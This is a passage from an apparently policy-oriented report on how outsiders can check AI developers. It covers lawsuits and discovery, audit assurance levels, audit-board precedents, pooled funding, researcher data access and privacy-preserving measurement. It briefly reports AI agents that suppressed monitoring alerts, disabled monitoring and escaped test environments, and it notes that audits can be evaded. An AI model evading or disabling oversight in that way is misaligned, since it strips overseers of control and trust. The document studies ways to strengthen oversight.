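An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which, much like a subpoena, can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. If a company refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The law keeps most of this material confidential, so the public may see little of it unless the FTC sues, settles or publishes a report.

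The agency can also study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they measure and monitor the negative effects of their chatbots on children. Outside testers have no comparable way to find out what a company measures about its own users.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in October 2026 and sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen a flawed testing environment.

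The investigation has already given outsiders a number they lacked. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint cites more than 80 losses of control over AI agents during tests, a count OpenAI gave the state. Nobody has confirmed that each one involved an attack on another organisation. The count depends on what OpenAI considers a loss of control, and it can't be converted to a rate without the total number of tests. It is unclear whether OpenAI supplied the figure because of the subpoena or volunteered it earlier.

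OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the state's allegations when the suit was filed.

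The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, but the court-ordered changes are likely to matter more.

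### What court discovery adds

If the case goes ahead, both sides will have to exchange evidence, a process called discovery. California could demand internal messages, training records and incident reports, and question employees under oath. An engineer's sworn testimony would count as evidence without the company's attestation, unlike the remarks OpenAI's staff make to Apollo Research. OpenAI could not block the testimony merely because it was embarrassing.

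Discovery could also cover subjects that OpenAI excluded from the Hugging Face inquiry, including earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. The state could call the dismissed researchers as witnesses if their evidence was relevant. California's rules let one side ask to test or sample the other's electronic information, so the state might seek access to a model and hire specialists to examine it. OpenAI would probably object that this was too burdensome or put its trade secrets at risk.

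In a lawsuit, the state can demand only what is relevant to its claims, and communications with lawyers are normally protected. A judge may restrict confidential documents to the lawyers and experts in the case. If the parties settle before trial, most of the evidence may never become public. Lawsuits are also slow, so the company may have replaced a model several times by the time an expert examines it.

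Discovery might be especially useful for everyday harms. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and adults, alleging among other things that it gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged suicide. Their lawyers could ask for the figures missing from OpenAI's published estimate of suicidal planning, such as the detector's error rates and how often ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply. They could also ask what executives knew about those figures when they decided to release a model.

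Lawsuits may, however, make companies less willing to disclose problems voluntarily. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report in October that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish less, or to invite fewer evaluators whose notes a court might later demand. Mandatory incident reports and audits reduce this problem because a developer that kept quiet would be breaking the law.

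## Proposals for funding, accreditation and researcher access

Lawsuits bring out evidence only after something has gone wrong, and only about the company being sued. Researchers and evaluators have proposed ways to produce evidence routinely, including a profession of AI auditors with its own inspectors, a common fund to pay the auditors, a legal right to company data, and shared testing facilities. Some of these already exist in other industries, with mixed results.

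### A profession of AI auditors

The most detailed plan comes from Brundage and colleagues, who published it in January 2026. They propose that private auditors, some of them nonprofits, use secure access to a company's confidential information to check whether its claims about safety and security are true and to judge its systems and practices against the relevant standards. The auditors would examine misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI and self-harm, a broader range than most invited testing covers today.

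The auditor would examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A developer might guard its public chatbot well while its staff use an internal model with wider permissions. Its API might be secure while the servers that store its models are not. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with the auditor ruling out more of these errors at each higher level. AALs describe how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion, unlike the Access Levels described earlier, which concern what a tester may see.

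| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion it can support | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, raw reasoning, filters on or off, some internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
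| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, interviews across departments | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
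| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It judged AAL-1 achievable at the time and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. AAL-3 looked very difficult to achieve, and AAL-4 looked infeasible.

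At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, compares its release records with its written policy, and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as access to internal records and staff interviews, but METR was answering a narrower question than an AAL-2 audit would.

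Three of the proposed rules address problems evaluators encountered in 2026. If a company refused access without adequate justification, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can, so the company would gain less by hiding something. Arbitrators or a standards body would settle disputes over redactions. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when they changed. The certificate rule needs a definition of a material change, which the industry doesn't yet have.

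A shortage of qualified people would limit all of these proposals. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people specialise full-time in evaluating frontier AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would be audited, also reports that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and adds that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic tier and specialist endorsements, for example in biosecurity, and extra training for academics. Their paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that might win work if audits became standard.

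### What the audit board's record shows

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, because accreditation means little if nobody can revoke it. The nonprofit would accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them for serious violations and revoke their credentials. It could inspect an audit by having another auditor repeat it with the same access.

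The precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had a lot to lose by offending Enron, and it was auditing work it had helped design.

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and must publish a report each time. Inspectors examine a sample of a firm's audits and record a serious deficiency if the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, even if the client's accounts were correct.

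The academic study *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes that the weight of the evidence, most of it from the PCAOB, suggests that inspections improve audit quality. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, by Defond and Lennox, is one of the more careful studies. It compared firms over time and found that auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' internal controls after inspectors had reported more deficiencies in their audits of those controls.

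The latest results are harder to interpret. Among the Big Four firms, the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still at 34 and 33 per cent (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*).

George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved so much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14 to 17 per cent, and puts the odds of such a large one-year fall happening by chance at one in 14,000. He suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's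 board members and cut its budget. The four firms' reports all had the same date the year before, but this time their dates spanned nine weeks, perhaps because some firms had contested their findings.

Kramer admits that this is speculation. The audits may have improved, or the PCAOB may have chosen easier ones to inspect. Outsiders can't tell, because the law keeps draft findings and firms' objections confidential. An AI board could avoid this problem by publishing each finding it drops and why, with trade secrets removed.

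Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports that the PCAOB also survived an attempt in Congress to eliminate it. To protect an AI board from any one government, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint and remove its members, and that many members come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Congress might not want to give foreign governments a say over who audits American companies.

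Even a strong board would not remove the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose and pay their own auditors, as publicly traded companies still do.

### Separating payment from choice

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) would remove that choice. The proposal follows the model of Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜV. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. TÜV organisations now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices.

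AI companies would pay a suggested 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. One that spent $20 billion would pay $10 million, which could cover up to ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each.

The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would decide who qualified as an assessor, choose one for each job, pay the fee and rotate assessors after a set period, so that a developer could not keep hiring whoever gave it the best results. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

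Koivula and Tlaie call for a second pair of eyes on assessors' work but don't describe random rechecks, which were part of the package that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. The fund could add them cheaply. Suppose an evaluator reports 50 results and has falsified five. If a second team repeats ten chosen at random, the chance that it picks none of the false ones is

(45 × 44 × … × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × … × 41) ≈ 0.31

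so the evaluator has a 69 per cent chance of being caught. Someone who did this in three audits would escape every time only 3 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that a repeat test reliably exposes a false result, which is reasonable for a fixed set of questions but not for open-ended red teaming.

The plan's main weakness is that it is voluntary. A developer that disliked its assessor could deny it access or stop paying. A law could make the payments compulsory, as the PCAOB's funding already is. The board's levy for 2026 is $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*. That money pays for the inspectors, not for the audits themselves. The levy is also 18.4 per cent lower than the year before, so the officials who approve a compulsory fund's budget can still shrink it.

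Insurers could pay for audits instead. An insurer has a good reason to hire a strict auditor, because it loses money if the auditor misses a danger. This applies only to harms that its policies cover, and some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues consider several such funding models and recommend none of them yet, because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

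### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Auditors see a company's records on behalf of others. The European Union has tried to give researchers direct access to data through Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA). It applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU and has two parts. Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, covers data that is already public, such as posts, and researchers apply to the company. Article 40(4) covers non-public data and came fully into effect in October 2025. It works as follows:

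1. The researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. This can be the one in the country where the company is based, often Ireland, or the one at home, which forwards the application, as a legal guide on Mondaq explains.
2. The regulator vets the researcher and the project. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose funding, protect the data and commit to publishing the results free of charge. The data must be necessary for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include risks to minors.
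3. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request stating which data to provide and how, for example in a secure environment.
4. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.
5. The researcher does the work. The regulator can end the access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

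The researcher chooses the question and the regulator decides on access, so a company can't reject a project to avoid embarrassing results. Outside studies of harm usually lack the totals needed to calculate rates, which Article 40(4) could supply.

Researcher access to platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act started slowly. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria, including proof of independence from commercial interests, according to *If at first you don’t succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and none had obtained data. An EU official told Brandstätter that the process was improving.

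Researchers have to specify the data they need, but *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that they may not know enough about a company's records to do so. The detailed EU rules, available on EUR-Lex, require companies to publish catalogues of their data. The catalogues need not be complete, though researchers may ask for data that isn't listed. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a circular funding problem. Funders often want proof of access before they award a grant, but researchers without a grant lack the time and legal help to apply for access.

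The simpler right to public data took years to enforce. X accepted only 4.7 per cent of requests, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give one research group access. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) explain in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the ruling lets researchers sue in the country where they are based. X has since promised free access and faster decisions. The Commission accepted these promises in July, but Samuel (2026) argues in *X's Data Access Remedies* that only new applications will show whether X keeps them.

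### Chatbots, American researchers and the stalled US bill

The DSA has no category for AI chatbots. Grok's images on X are public posts on a designated platform, so the public-data rule should cover them, but that reasoning does not extend to private chats. The EU recently designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web, according to Bruns's conference notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI could argue that its duties cover only searches and not, for example, a conversation about suicide. A researcher would have to apply for data on such conversations to find out whether the regulator agrees.

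Americans may be able to use the public-data rule. The German commentary *Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission, in its decision against X, rejected the idea that researchers must be located in the EU. That decision did not concern non-public data, and an American seeking such data would have a stronger case as part of a European university's team. The research must also concern risks in the EU. A study of German teenagers' chats might reveal a fault that also affects American teenagers, but it wouldn't show how often American teenagers encounter it.

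The nearest American equivalent is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2022 and again in 2023. The National Science Foundation would have reviewed research proposals, and the Federal Trade Commission would have set privacy rules and enforced access. Congress passed neither version. The bill targeted services where users share content with each other, so it would probably not have covered private chatbot conversations unless Congress had widened its definition.

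### Shared facilities

A right to data is more useful when there is a safe way to exercise it. Secure rooms let people read sensitive records without taking copies. In another method, the researcher writes a program using made-up records, the company or a regulator checks it, and a protected system runs it on the real records and releases only the approved totals. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, supports this method. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried it in secure hardware that protected both the model and the test questions, though Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems not in commercial use.

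Developers could keep each major release, with its filters and standing instructions, available to vetted researchers for perhaps two years, so that a second team could repeat a test after a newer model had replaced the one tested. Storing an old model costs little, but running it occupies expensive hardware, and it may have flaws that criminals could exploit.

Publicly funded computing credits would help people who can't afford to run large tests. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in depended on free credits from OpenAI, worth far more than most academic budgets. If a public agency bought the credits and independent reviewers distributed them, researchers wouldn't have to depend on the developer. The agency could still be slow or prefer conventional projects.

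Incident databases collect reports of failures so that other companies can avoid repeating them. In aviation, airlines must report accidents and major incidents, and investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes. With a similar database for AI, every developer could learn about a new way for agents to escape a test environment. The database could not measure how common a harm is, because the number of reports depends on whether people notice and report it.

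### Measuring harmful self-harm advice without identifying users

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful replies about self-harm. She could combine several of these designs if she had a legal right to the data or the company's consent.

The researcher first publishes her analysis plan and a definition of "harmful reply" that she wrote with clinicians. The company lists 10 million conversations from one month, at most one per user, and replaces account details with codes. It then publishes a hash of the list, so any later change to the list can be detected. The researcher waits until the hash is published to supply the random numbers that select the sample, so the company can't steer her away from conversations with harmful replies. An auditor checks that the company left nothing out of the list.

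Screening software inside the secure system sorts the conversations by how likely they are to concern self-harm. Clinicians who don't work for the company then read a random sample from each group in a secure room, after software has removed names, places and other identifying details. The researcher receives only the totals. The numbers here are invented:

| Screening score | Conversations | Sample read | Harmful replies found | Estimated total |
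|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Medium | 180,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 900 |
| Low | 9,800,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 13,000 | 110 | 2,900 |

Each estimate is the share of harmful replies in the sample multiplied by the size of the group. The overall rate is 2,900 in 10 million, or 29 per 100,000 conversations.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where the clinicians found no harmful replies. By the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would add about 2,900 harmful replies and double the total. The clinicians would have to read 100,000 low-scoring conversations to reduce that margin to about 290, which would take 5,000 hours at three minutes each.

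Privacy protection also reduces accuracy somewhat. Someone comparing two published totals might be able to work out whether a particular person was in the data. To prevent this, the secure system can add a small random number to each count before releasing it. An error of one in the high-scoring group's count changes the estimate by only 20 conversations, but the same error in the low-scoring group's count changes the estimate by 980.

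A conversation about suicide may contain unique details that could identify the user even after names are removed, so the clinicians need confidentiality agreements as well as a locked room. They must also be able to alert the company, through the code, if a user seems to be in immediate danger. The study would measure harmful replies rather than injuries, and because the sample includes at most one conversation per user, researchers would learn little about people who talk to the chatbot for hours every day. A second team could check the result by rerunning the saved program on a fresh sample from the same month.

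### Objections

One objection is that audits may give false reassurance. Many people think a financial audit guarantees that there was no fraud, which auditors don't claim. In aviation, regulators certified the design of the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. Boeing had certified 96 per cent of the parts itself, and 39 per cent of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

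Brundage and colleagues recommend that each audit report state its assurance level and what the auditor could not examine. That would help an insurer or a regulator, but a company could still advertise that it was "independently audited" without giving those details. A rule requiring anyone who mentions an audit to give its assurance level and date would help more.

Small firms could find audits unaffordable. A $300,000 AAL-1 audit would cost 6 per cent of annual revenue for a company that makes $5 million a year, but only 0.06 per cent for one that makes $500 million. Under the pooled fund, a company that spent $20 million on AI would pay only $10,000, and larger companies would in effect subsidise its audit. The usual response is to exempt small developers, and the laws and bills discussed earlier set high thresholds. But a small company can build a dangerous model. One trained on specialised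 biological data might do badly on general tests and still be useful for making a weapon, so regulators would need the power to apply the rules to such a model even if its developer is otherwise exempt.

Established auditors and developers might also benefit. The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the US stock market's value. If a few AI evaluators write the accreditation rules, they could shut out universities, campaign groups and newcomers. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation take part in audits in limited roles, but someone who wants to test a public chatbot without joining an audit team would still need a safe harbour.

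The table compares what each design would do about the main obstacles to outside testing. A dash means little or no direct effect.

| Design | Access | Prevalence | Repeatability | Legal risk | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-2 audit | Internal records and staff | Only if the auditor samples user data | Auditor reruns some company tests | Contract gives permission | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Public summary; full report to the company's board |
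| Audit-oversight board | – | – | Board can have audits repeated | – | Can punish lenient auditors | Inspection reports |
| Pooled fund with random assignment and rechecks | Needs a law to compel entry | – | Second team repeats a sample | – | Developer neither chooses nor pays directly | Depends on the contract |
| Right to data, as in Article 40(4) | Company data, but not the model's workings | Can supply the denominator | Others can request the same data | Regulator authorises the work | Regulator decides on access | Researcher must publish |
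| Queries on private data | Totals without the raw records | Can produce rates | Others can rerun the program | Covers approved queries | Depends on who approves them | Approved totals only |
| Preserved versions and public credits | Withdrawn models | – | Others can repeat old tests | – | Less reliance on developers' gifts | – |
| Incident database | Reports from many companies | No denominator | Helps if reports are detailed | May expose those who report | – | Shares failures widely |
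| Safe harbour | Protects existing accounts | – | Lets others repeat a test | Reduces lawsuits and bans | Testers need no invitation | Allowed, usually after a delay |
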